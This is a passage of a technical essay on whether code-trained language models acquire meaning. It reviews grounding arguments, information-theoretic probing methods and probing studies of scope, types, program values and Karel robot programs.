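Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a related argument to code in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something external to language. In their example, a learner trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub must give the result of running a program, possibly one it has already seen. In her 2023 University of Washington lecture slides, *Neural language models*, Bender concedes that the test is unfair and says this is the point, because the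 training data lack the meaning, which for Java is what the machine is supposed to do.

But some code does contain results. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check other code, often by asserting that a call returns a certain value. Someone who adds `assert f() == 1` below the first version of our program has written its output into the text. Bender and Koller acknowledged that unit tests might amount to a weak form of grounding, and the slides exclude them by stipulating that the learner does not understand what they mean. This leaves open whether a learner could work out what `assert` means from how programmers use it.

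### What assertions can and cannot reveal

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, put this question in mathematical terms. Write $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L$ for the value of an expression $e$ in a context $\kappa$ (the text to its left and right) when the language is $L$. They give the learner an assertion oracle, which truthfully answers any question of the form "Do these two expressions have the same value here?":

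$$\aleph_L(e,e'\mid\kappa)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } [\![e\mid\kappa]\!]_L=[\![e'\mid\kappa]\!]_L\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The oracle is an idealised stand-in for unlimited text by programmers who mostly write assertions that pass. The learner must turn each expression into a representation after a finite number of queries to the oracle. A separate procedure, without access to the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages is emulatable if a single learner and a single procedure can do this without error for every language in the class.

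For some classes of languages, a learner can represent expressions so that equal representations mean equal values. One such class is the strongly transparent languages, in which each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. The learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and represent an expression by the position of the first string with the same value. In simple arithmetic, `2+2` and `3+1` are both represented by the position of the string `4`.

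Python is not strongly transparent, because `x` can stand for different values in different places. To show what can go wrong, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that are like Python except for a built-in constant `M`, whose value differs from one language to the next and can be infinite. The programs look like this, with various numbers in place of 1000:

```python
def leq():
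    return 1000 < M
print(leq())
```

The learner has to find out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`. Suppose it asks about programs containing 10, 100 and 1000, and the oracle answers "same" each time. These answers fit both an infinite `M` and an `M` of 1001. But in a program containing 5000, `leq()` is true if `M` is infinite and false if `M` is 1001. The learner has produced the same representations for both languages, so the procedure gives the same verdict for both and is wrong about one. More questions don't help, because after any finite number of them, a larger finite `M` fits all the answers.

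The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know `M` in advance, may ask only finitely many questions and must never be wrong. It also assumes that programs have no user input or other outside state. If the numbers in the programs have an upper limit, the learner can learn all it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten questions for numbers up to 1000. If `M` is known, the family shrinks to one language, which is emulatable.

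Merrill and colleagues conclude that constructs like variable binding can make emulation impossible. That is true of their family, but the difficulty comes from the infinitely many candidates for `M`, and names that change their value do not create it by themselves. A learner that is given Python's syntax and only has to find out whether scope is lexical or dynamic can do so by asking whether `f()` has the same value as `1` in the last line of our program. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that text can't reveal a scoping rule, at least to a learner that already has the right candidates.

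Ordinary training doesn't supply candidates or let a network choose its questions. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested what such training can do. They trained small transformers on equations between logical formulas, such as `(T∧F)=(F∨F)`, in which neither side was ever just `T` or `F`. They then trained a probe to judge from the hidden states whether two new formulas had the same truth-value. For a model built like GPT-2, a simple probe was right 98.8% of the time, against about 50% for an untrained network. For each equation `a=b`, the training text also contained `a=a`, `b=b` and `b=a`, which showed how the equals sign behaves. Without these additions, accuracy fell to 50.5%.

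In a second language with the same syntax, `(¬T)` changed the meaning of `T` in a neighbouring part of the formula, much as a declaration changes what a later name stands for. Accuracy dropped to 79.9%. These results show that such learning is possible and that dependence on context makes it harder, but the models had about 87 million parameters, so the results don't set a limit for larger models.

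Assertions of equality can show which expressions have the same truth-value, but no amount of them can show whether `T` means true or false. Suppose `T` meant false, `F` meant true, `∧` meant "or" and `∨` meant "and". Every formula would then have the opposite truth-value, so any two formulas that agreed before would still agree, and the training text would be exactly the same.

### The vector grounding problem

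Stevan Harnad described the same gap in 1990, when he asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner would go from symbols to more symbols and never reach the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the question to the vectors that neural networks compute with, asking what could make a vector about anything in the world, independently of how people interpret it.

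"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five senses in which researchers use "grounding". A representation may be linked to the thing it stands for (referential grounding), to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to what two speakers have established in conversation, or to a store of recorded facts. The paper argues that only referential grounding can explain how a model's internal states could be about the world, because the other four only connect representations to other representations. Relations among words, for example, fit indefinitely many coherent networks of meaning, so something else has to pick out the one that matches our world.

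Training on richer data does not necessarily fix the content of a model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on complete recordings of everything that millions of people have ever seen, heard and done. It would learn much more about the structure of the world than a text-only model, but it too would only be predicting the next piece of a record. Similarly, a model of code trained on execution traces would learn far more about what programs do, but the tables of variables and values it learned to predict would still be records of runs.

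Their proposed solution relies on the informational and historical relations that theories of content already use. Text carries information about the world because its writers have interacted with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models, particularly those fine-tuned on people's ratings of their answers, also have the right kind of history. Training on code can provide such a history more directly. Rewarding a model when the programs it writes pass their tests favours states that help to get the running program's behaviour right. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post of the same title that language models now more often work inside systems that use tools. An interpreter would be one such tool.

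Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the grounding problem is unsolved. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, rejects the approach because he finds it implausible that language models are sources of mental content. He proposes asking instead whether their words meet the conditions for linguistic content, which depends on a language that already exists. Drawing on Gareth Evans's account of names, he argues that a model can use a name meaningfully even though it can't help introduce or sustain the practice of using that name.

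Grindrod's approach works well for code. When a model writes `return x` in the body of `g`, Python's rules make that `x` refer to the module's variable, regardless of the model's hidden states. For the same reason, the approach can't tell us what the hidden states represent. The `x` would be just as meaningful if the model had chosen the line by indentation alone.

### Is the formal meaning of code only more syntax?

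Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires something outside language, but the declaration of `x` is inside the program. This could mean either that code avoids the grounding problem or that its formal meaning is not meaning in their sense.

The strongest argument for the first conclusion starts with formal semantics, which settles what counts as correct. We can know that `g`'s `x` is global without knowing what the programmer intended. The network also has causal contact with what the name refers to, since the declaration is among its input tokens. The reference depends on the language's rules as well as the text, since the rule change after Python 2.0 altered it for some programs. For closed programs, even the run-time state follows from the text and the rules, as Merrill and colleagues point out.

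The argument for the second conclusion is that a formal semantics translates one notation into another. Plotkin's rules take a program and a store and produce another program and store. Someone who had no idea what a number is could apply them by matching patterns, as Searle does in his Chinese room. On this view, a network that reproduced every trace perfectly would have learned a second formal system. The swapped interpretation of `T` and `F` supports this, as does the fact that people, rather than the rules of Python, determine whether an `x` of 5 stands for five euros or five patients.

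A defender of formal meaning can answer that the store assigns `x` the number five, and that the numeral `5` is only one way of writing it. This describes the definition correctly but doesn't explain how a network's state could be about the number. For values, the worry that formal meaning is just more syntax is therefore partly justified, and a link to actual runs, such as training on test results, would help address it.

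The worry is much weaker for scope. We may call the link between a name and its declaration syntax in a broad sense, as Plotkin's phrase "context-sensitive aspects" allows. But this link is a different property from indentation or the absence of an assignment, and a state can misrepresent it. To show that a network represents scope, we don't need to connect its states to euros or patients, but we do need evidence that they track this link rather than a simpler property that usually occurs with it. Jin and Rinard also answer the argument from form empirically, by looking for program states in a model trained on program text.

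## Information a probe can read out

Researchers looking for program states inside a network usually start by training a probe on its hidden states and measuring the probe's accuracy. That accuracy depends on the hidden states, but also on the programs in the dataset and on how much the probe can learn by itself. For example, if 90% of the names in a dataset are local, a probe that always answers "local" scores 90% without using the hidden states.

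### Why the text sets the limit

Harding's first criterion uses mutual information instead of accuracy. This deals with the lopsided collection, because always answering "local" removes no uncertainty. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that probing is best understood as estimating mutual information. They then showed that, if so, we know the result of probing in advance.

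Their argument uses the data-processing inequality. If $S$ is the text, $Z$ the property and $h$ any function of the text, then

$$I(Z;S) \ge I(Z;h(S)).$$

A network computes its hidden states from its input text, and processing can't add information about $Z$, so the states can't hold more of it than the text does. They usually hold just as much, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the states as long as no two texts produce the same states. Pimentel and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that no two do, since there are far more possible vectors than texts, but they set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

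The text of a complete Python program determines what every name refers to, so any hidden state from which one could recover the program contains full information about scope. An untrained network with random weights can also have such states, once attention has brought the whole program to the position being probed. The mutual information with scope is therefore the same for the trained network, the untrained network and the source file.

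Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, because a lower loss gives a tighter estimate. On their view there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the states encoding it. But their own measurements show how far real probes are from the ideal. They compared the states of BERT with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs. In English, the part of speech of a word had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe given the fastText vector reduced this to 0.39 bits, and one given the BERT state reduced it to 0.23. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText only 0.23. An ideal probe would never do worse with BERT, since a BERT state determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The trained probes couldn't extract the information with the training examples they had. Pimentel and colleagues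 took this as a reason to look for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed a suitable definition. It measures information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[h](Z)\right],\qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(h\to Z)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid h).$$

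The first quantity is the loss of the best probe in the family, where $f[h](Z)$ is the probability the probe gives to the true label. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the corresponding loss when the probe sees no state. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information.

A hidden state can carry information that a linear probe can't extract. Suppose a module sets `x` to 1, a function `f` sets its own `x` to 2, and two lines print `x`. Each print line is either inside `f` or at module level, and the four combinations are equally common. A logistic regression is trained to predict, from a hidden state, whether both lines refer to the same variable. The state contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$. $a$ is 1 if the first line is inside `f` and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the same for the second line. The lines refer to the same variable exactly when $a=b$, so the state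 carries 1 bit of mutual information about the answer. But no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones. The probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero.

If a later layer adds a third number that is 1 when $a=b$ and 0 otherwise, the same kind of probe answers correctly every time. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues point out that computation can create usable information, which violates the data-processing inequality. We can therefore credit a network with usable information that the source file lacks.

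Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Conditional probing* to answer Pimentel and colleagues. An encrypted document and its readable version carry the same mutual information about the document's topic, yet decryption is useful. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that probing is worthwhile and that mutual information is the wrong target. The drawback is that every result depends on the chosen family of probes, and that choice amounts to a hypothesis about how the network lays out the property. Linear probes are a sensible first choice for transformers because attention and the perceptron both begin by taking weighted sums of a hidden state's entries. But the later layers can do more than take one weighted sum, so a linear probe may underestimate what they could extract.

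### Subtracting what the spelling gives away

Usable information about scope can still come entirely from the names. The usual remedy is to probe a baseline as well, such as the token vectors before the first layer, and subtract its score, but the result can be badly misleading. For example, a collection might contain 100 uses of names: 40 of `total`, always global; 40 of `i`, always local; and 20 of `x`, half of them global. A probe given only the spelling gets 90 right. If a hidden state records the scope of every `x` and nothing about the other names, a probe on it gets all 20 uses of `x` right and guesses the other 80, for a total of about 60. The subtraction gives −30, even though the state records scope in exactly the cases where the spelling doesn't determine it.

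Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues proposed, gives the baseline to both probes. With $B$ for the baseline and zeros in place of the missing state, the score is

$$\text{Perf}([B;h])-\text{Perf}([B;0]).$$

In the example, the difference is 100 − 90 = 10 points. If performance is measured by negative cross-entropy loss, the difference estimates how much usable information $h$ adds to $B$ about the label.

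Conditional probing changed an earlier finding about ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. Ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss in the second layer was information already available from the word itself.

For scope, the baseline could include the clues used by the crude rules from the `f`, `g` and `h` programs, such as the line's indentation or whether the name has been assigned since the last `def`. A positive score would then mean that the state helps the probe predict scope better than these clues alone. The probe could still be using a clue that the experimenter forgot, or one that the probe family can't extract from the baseline.

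### Control tasks and selectivity

Another check measures how well a probe can do by memorisation alone. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each English word a part of speech drawn at random from the 45 tags in use, and kept that tag the same wherever the word occurred. Because the random tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

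Their results for the first layer of ELMo show why the check matters:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Perceptron with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Perceptron with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large perceptron learned arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that words were organised by part of speech in the state. Shrinking it to ten units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and more than tripled selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

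When selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe exploited spurious features (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), but the property may still be present. A high score on the control task can also come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A state that makes a word easy to recognise also makes its random tag easy to learn. This may be why ELMo's first layer gave the linear probe slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

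Pimentel and colleagues' more basic complaint is that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves a good deal of it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe. A probe that has to memorise arbitrary labels needs a longer description, so the measure penalises it without a separate limit on probe size.

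Hewitt and Liang's control can't be used unchanged on the `f`, `g` and `h` programs. Every variable is called `x`, so all of them would get the same random label, any probe would score 100% on the control task, and selectivity could never exceed zero. The control has to match the shortcut available in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a good example. It probes for whether a state copied from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on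 a scale where chance and perfect ranking are 0.5 apart. An experiment on scope could assign random labels by line number or indentation pattern.

### Syntax trees and data flow in older models

Early probes of code models mostly looked for syntax. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) tried to recover the whole syntax tree of a piece of code from the hidden states of its tokens. The probe projects each hidden state onto a few directions and measures the distance between neighbouring tokens in this smaller space. Training adjusts the directions so that the distance is larger when the smallest subtree containing both tokens is taller. The order of these distances by size, together with predicted labels for the nodes, is enough to rebuild the tree.

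The probe was trained on 20,000 pieces of code per language, and its trees were compared with those of a parser. On Python, the best model, GraphCodeBERT, reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 would mean that the trees matched exactly. Token vectors without context reached 0.36, and a network with randomly initialised layers reached 0.37. The best results came from the middle layers, and 64 to 128 of the 768 directions were enough.

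The gap over the random network shows that training made the trees much easier to read out. But training on code specifically was not essential, because RoBERTa, trained on books and Wikipedia, scored 0.68 and beat one of the code models. A syntax tree is also not semantic content in the sense used here, because the subtree for `return x` is the same in `g` and `h` even though `x` refers to a different variable in each.

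Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, were more pessimistic about models of the same period, with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They checked, without training a classifier, whether the vectors for pairs of tokens form clusters that match labels such as the tokens' distance in the syntax tree. For example, `if` and `var1` are two steps apart in `if var1:` and three in `if var1 == var2:`. For such keyword-identifier pairs, the clusters in GraphCodeBERT's last layer gave the right distance 79% of the time when it was two steps and 49% when it was six.

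The results were better for data flow, which describes where a variable's value comes from. GraphCodeBERT's clusters identified 94% of the pairs in which one variable takes its value directly from the other and 93% of those in which one is computed from the other, but only 71% of the unrelated pairs. Data flow is closer to meaning than distance in a tree is. However, GraphCodeBERT's training had included data flow, and direct links tend to join two occurrences of the same name, so matching spelling would already predict many of them.

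Anand and colleagues went further than their figures support when they concluded that the models fail to encode relations between keywords and identifiers and so can't properly follow a program's flow. An accuracy of 49% is far above the 20% expected from uniform guessing among five distances, and AST-Probe had found syntax easiest to read before the last layer. They also usually found more clusters than labels, and took this as a sign that the models encode these relations non-linearly. If so, a weak result from a linear probe would be poor evidence of what the states contain.

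### Types

Types belong to static semantics, so a probe for them comes closer to the scope of this report. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, July 2026) tested two older code models, SantaCoder with 1.1 billion parameters and CodeLlama with 7 billion. Gorgone and Carcassi generated 90,000 programs in Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. Each program defines two functions that accept different types, then calls one of them with part of the function's name missing. In one Python example, the first function returns `x + 1`, the second returns `len(xs)`, and the call passes the number 30328, so only the first function fits.

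At the point where the model has to fill in the name, Gorgone and Carcassi trained linear probes on every layer to predict which function belongs there, the type of the argument (one of eight) and the type of the result (again one of eight). In a second version of the programs, the variable and function names announced a wrong type. These are the selectivity scores for probes trained and tested on Python without annotations, at the best layer:

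| What the probe predicts | Maximum | CodeLlama | CodeLlama, misleading names | SantaCoder | SantaCoder, misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which function fits | 50 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Type of the argument | 87.5 | 84 | 61 | 85 | 76 |
| Type of the result | 87.5 | 44 | 32 | 40 | 32 |

The control gave each token a fresh random label. No probe can predict such labels for unseen programs, so the control score stayed near chance, and selectivity here means accuracy above chance. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's version, it doesn't test for memorisation, which Gorgone and Carcassi relied on randomised names and values to prevent. The misleading names are the more demanding test, because a probe that followed only the names would have been wrong every time. With those names, CodeLlama's score for the argument's type fell by 23 points and SantaCoder's by 9, so the names interfere with the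 type information but don't account for it.

The argument's type is the easiest of the three to read out, since a number or a quoted string in the text often reveals it. Finding the result's type requires combining the argument with the right function. The probes did this well when the programs stated their types, as in Java, scoring 91 for CodeLlama and 83 for SantaCoder. Without annotations, they were right in a little over half of the programs and could hardly identify the right function.

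Transfer between languages was also uneven. Probes trained only on untyped Python to read the argument's type scored 47 and 73 on Java. In the other direction, probes trained on Java to read the result's type scored 4 and 15 on untyped Python. Gorgone and Carcassi say the two languages share type representations. The evidence for this is good for the type of a value, but weak for the type that a function call produces in code that doesn't state it. Other researchers study the role a variable plays in a program, as in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026).

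### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

*Legible Failures* (2026) describes probes that recover the correct link between a name and a value in the prompt on trials where the model gives the wrong answer. The values change from trial to trial, so the model can't have memorised them in training. This result may seem to show that the model had the right answer internally but lost it before producing the output.

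A probe that recovers the correct answer from the hidden state when the model errs doesn't by itself show that information was lost between the state and the output. For example, a model that reads the first version of the `f`, `g` and `h` program and has to answer 1 or 2 might wrongly give 2 the higher score. Whenever a model choosing between two answers errs, the correct answer is the one with the lower score. Someone who looks only at errors can therefore always recover the correct answer from the output scores, without access to the hidden states. To show that information was lost, a probe on the hidden state has to outperform a decoder that sees the output scores.

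The same group made this comparison in a follow-up preprint in September 2026. It used Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. At the end of training, a probe on the 1.4-billion-parameter model recovered the correct link on 95% of the failed trials, compared with 17% for guessing among the six candidates. But on errors late in training, a decoder given the final hidden state did not do detectably better than one given the candidates' output scores. In another test, six models had to track the value of a variable through short Python programs. When they got it wrong, a probe found the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing would, but it never did better than the model's output scores.

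Results for program values also depend heavily on the baseline used for random guessing. The `f`, `g` and `h` program contains the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If the possible answers run from 0 to 9, a random guess is right 10% of the time. A probe that detects which numbers occur in the text, and picks one of those at random, is right 33% of the time without any information about what the program does. The fair baseline is therefore one divided by the number of distinct candidate values in the prompt.

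On real code, how well probes appear to do depends on the guess they are compared with. In one study, researchers ran Python solutions from two standard collections of programming problems and trained probes on four code models to predict a variable's final value. The probes were right 2.8 to 3.7 times as often as a guess among all possible values, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times as often as a guess among the values in the prompt, which is right about 31% of the time. The researchers could not rule out a ratio of 1 in this second comparison for any of the four models. Results were similar on a task about the contents of boxes, where probes found the contents as first stated in 54% to 87% of cases but the contents after later changes in at most 29%.

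These results don't show that the models fail to represent computed values. In another test, the models predicted the outputs of short functions and made only 7 to 12 errors each. The plan had called for at least 40, so the group considers the result inconclusive. Some of the files used in the follow-up are not yet public, so outsiders can't repeat every analysis. The work comes from a small company, and Y Combinator's *Perseus* page lists co-author Samrath Chadha as the founder of a start-up whose first product helps coding agents find relevant code.

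### What success and failure allow one to conclude

A successful probe for scope shows that probes of its kind can read the label from a given layer and position, on programs like those in the test. With a suitable baseline, it also shows that the probe can read more from the states than from the spelling or whatever else the baseline contains. This is representation at Baker and colleagues' Level 2. However, *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, notes that recovering an answer with an external readout doesn't settle whether the model's remaining computation can decode it from the same state. The probe may also have derived the meaning from a stored copy of the text. Experiments with an alternative semantics address this possibility.

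A failed probe shows only that this family of probes, with this much training data, did not find the label at this place. Researchers often draw a broader conclusion, that the states contain no information about the label. But when the program's text determines the scope of a name, states computed from the whole program almost certainly contain some information about that scope. Even a clerical error can make a probe fail. Gorgone and Carcassi first ran CodeLlama with the fill-in marker accidentally split into four tokens, and the probes became more accurate once they had corrected this.

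A probe's failure is more informative when the same set-up succeeds elsewhere. CodeLlama's probes scored 50 out of 50 at picking the right function in Java and 12 out of 50 in untyped Python. Both tests used the same kind of probe and the same number of programs, so a broken probe is an unlikely explanation. Whatever CodeLlama computes about the choice of function is probably much less accessible to a linear probe when the code doesn't state its types.

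## Program state or a record of the program text

Suppose a probe can predict from a network's hidden states where a robot stands after three commands. The hidden states may contain the robot's position, or they may contain only the starting point and the commands. In the second case, the probe has learned what the commands do, but the network may not have. Under what Jin and Rinard call the syntactic record hypothesis, hidden states store only the program text and inputs, and the probe works out the meaning. Their main experiment, published in 2024, tests this hypothesis by changing what the commands mean after the network has written the program. Their 2023 preprint, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, included an earlier form of the test.

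### Robot programs and grids

Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s in which a program steers a robot around a grid with obstacles. Jin and Rinard used 8-by-8 grids and five commands. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it on the spot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. They left out Karel's loops and conditionals, so a program is a list of commands, and each command produces exactly one new program state.

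Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random grids. The training text for each program contained the five starting grids and the five resulting grids, followed by the program. Each square is one token, so the grids take up 640 tokens and the program only a handful more. The text omits the grids produced by intermediate commands. The pairs of grids resemble the unit tests that Bender and Koller set aside, but nothing in the text explains what the pairs are for. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on this text, purely to predict the next token.

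Jin and Rinard then gave the model new pairs of grids and had it write the program. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids, even if it differed from the program that had produced them. The finished model succeeded in 92.4% of cases. On grids made in the same way as the training data, its programs were also shorter on average than the originals, so it was not simply reproducing the statistics of the training programs. They note that always choosing the likeliest next token explains part of this difference.

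Jin and Rinard divide training into three phases. In the first half, which they call babbling, about 10% of programs were correct and the output was repetitive. At one point the model answered every request with nine `pickMarker` commands. In the third quarter, which they call syntax acquisition, the programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, which they call semantics acquisition, variety hardly changed and accuracy climbed above 90%. These names describe changes in the model's output, so looking for a matching change in its hidden states required probes.

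### Reading the robot's state

While the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard ran the unfinished program on the starting grids to find the true program state after each command. They paired each program state with the hidden state from which the model had produced the command, averaged over all layers into one vector of 1,024 numbers. Averaging avoids having to choose a layer, but the model's later layers never receive this average, and we can't tell from the result where in the network the information is.

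The probes had to predict the direction the robot faces, its position relative to its starting square, and whether it faces an obstacle. The semantic-content score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

$$\text{score}=\sqrt[3]{a_{\text{direction}}\cdot a_{\text{position}}\cdot a_{\text{obstacle}}}.$$

For states after a single command, the linear probe's accuracy was 46.7% for direction, 85.0% for position and 73.7% for obstacles, which gives a score of 66.4. Position is easy to predict because one command can move the robot at most one square. The score can therefore be respectable even when accuracy on direction is poor.

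At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2 over programs of all lengths, a probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3. During the second half of training, the scores rose closely in line with the share of correct programs ($R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.90). This correlation is weaker evidence than the $R^2$ values suggest, because it rests on about ten snapshots of one training run, and any two quantities that improve steadily during training will correlate.

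Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the program state one and two commands ahead, and the two-layer probe scored 79.2 and 77.3. For comparison, they calculated the score for always predicting the true current state, which was 83.9 one command ahead and 75.6 two commands ahead. The probe beat this baseline only at two commands, by less than two points. Its score also fell more slowly with distance. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model encodes what it "intends" to write next.

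The prompt may explain some of this, because it shows where the robot ends up, and towards the end of a program the future state is the final grid or close to it. In another test, Jin and Rinard blanked out the final grids and made the model follow the original programs instead of writing its own. The scores for future states fell to 56.7 and 53.9. Since the model could no longer predict the upcoming commands either, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the missing grids.

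Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model might be recalling states from its training data. Every training program had at least six commands, so the data never paired a shorter sequence, such as a program's first three commands, with its final grid. The two-layer probe still got the direction right 87% to 89% of the time after one to five commands. Three commands followed by three marker commands do leave the robot in the same place as the first three alone, but a model could exploit this only if it had learned that marker commands don't move the robot, which is itself a fact about meaning. Jin and Rinard did find signs of some recall. The one-layer probe's accuracy on direction peaked at 82.1% after six commands, the shortest length in the training data.

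### The same text with new meanings

None of this rules out the syntactic record hypothesis, because a probe trained on the correct states could have learned to follow the commands itself. Jin and Rinard use a control to test for this.

1. Keep the programs that the model wrote and the hidden states recorded while it wrote them.
2. Reassign the meanings of the commands, which gives an alternative semantics.
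3. Run every program again from the same starting grids under the new meanings, and record the new program states.
4. Train a new probe to predict the new program states from the old hidden states.
5. Compare its score with that of the original probe.

If the hidden states contain only the starting grids and the commands, the new probe has the same information as the first and should learn the new meanings about as well as the first learned the old ones. If they contain the robot's state under the original meanings, the new probe has to convert it to the state under the new meanings and should do worse. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares the probe to a forensic analyst with a pile of data, who might find a record of the robot's movements or might find the instructions and follow them. The random labels of an ordinary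 control task can't distinguish these cases, because no rule connects the labels to the program and even a probe that was good at following instructions would fail on them.

Jin and Rinard tried two alternative semantics. The "flip" semantics swaps `turnLeft` and `turnRight` and leaves the other commands unchanged. The "adversarial" semantics, the only one of the two in the 2023 preprint, changes all five commands. `pickMarker` turns the robot right, `putMarker` turns it left, `turnRight` moves it forward, `turnLeft` turns it right, and `move` turns it left.

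Here is a four-command program for a robot on open ground, initially facing north. Positions are measured in squares east and north of the starting point.

| Command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 0), north | (0, 0), north | (0, 0), north |
| `turnRight` | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west | (0, 1), north |
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west | (0, 1), west |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0), north | (−1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |
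| `move` | (1, 1), north | (−1, 1), north | (0, 1), west |

The flipped path is the mirror image of the original one, so as long as no obstacle gets in the way, anyone who knows the original state and the starting direction can work out the flipped state without seeing the program. The original state doesn't determine the adversarial state in this way. The program `move`, `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft` also ends at (1, 1) facing north under the original meanings, but under the adversarial ones it ends at (−1, 0) facing west, not at (0, 1).

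These are the semantic-content scores for the current state at the end of training:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All the scores fell under both alternatives, and fell further under the adversarial one, as Jin and Rinard had expected. They concluded that the hidden states contain more than a syntactic record. The control also revealed a false positive. During the babbling phase, the original scores were sometimes high because a probe can easily learn what a few repeated programs do. The flip scores were equally high, so the difference was close to zero.

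### How much the drop proves

The flip semantics exchanges left and right, and it is a fair comparison because following the exchanged commands is exactly as hard as following the normal ones. If the hidden states were purely a record of the program text, the flip score should equal the original score. The linear probe's score fell by 5.9 points under the flip semantics, while the score of the probe with two hidden layers fell by only 1.7 points.

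The drop probably shrinks because the larger probes can compute the mirror image. They have to exchange east and west if the robot starts out facing north, and north and south if it starts out facing east. A linear probe cannot combine two facts in this way, as in the example of the two print lines, but a small network can. We should therefore expect a small drop if the hidden states do contain the robot's state, and Jin and Rinard acknowledge this when they call flip a very strong baseline. But we should expect almost the same result if the hidden states contain only a record of the program text, so with these probes flip provides little evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

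Part of the flip drop may also come from the prompt. The prompt's final grids result from the original meanings, so a hidden state that merely carried over the robot's final position would help the original probe more than the flip probe. With the final grids blanked out, the drop almost disappeared. For the state one command back, it went from 4.5 points to 0.7 for the linear probe, from 1.9 to 0.3 with one hidden layer, and from 1.7 to 0.1 with two. Jin and Rinard point out that the linear probe's remaining drop grew with the model's accuracy over training, but a drop of 0.7 points is weak evidence.

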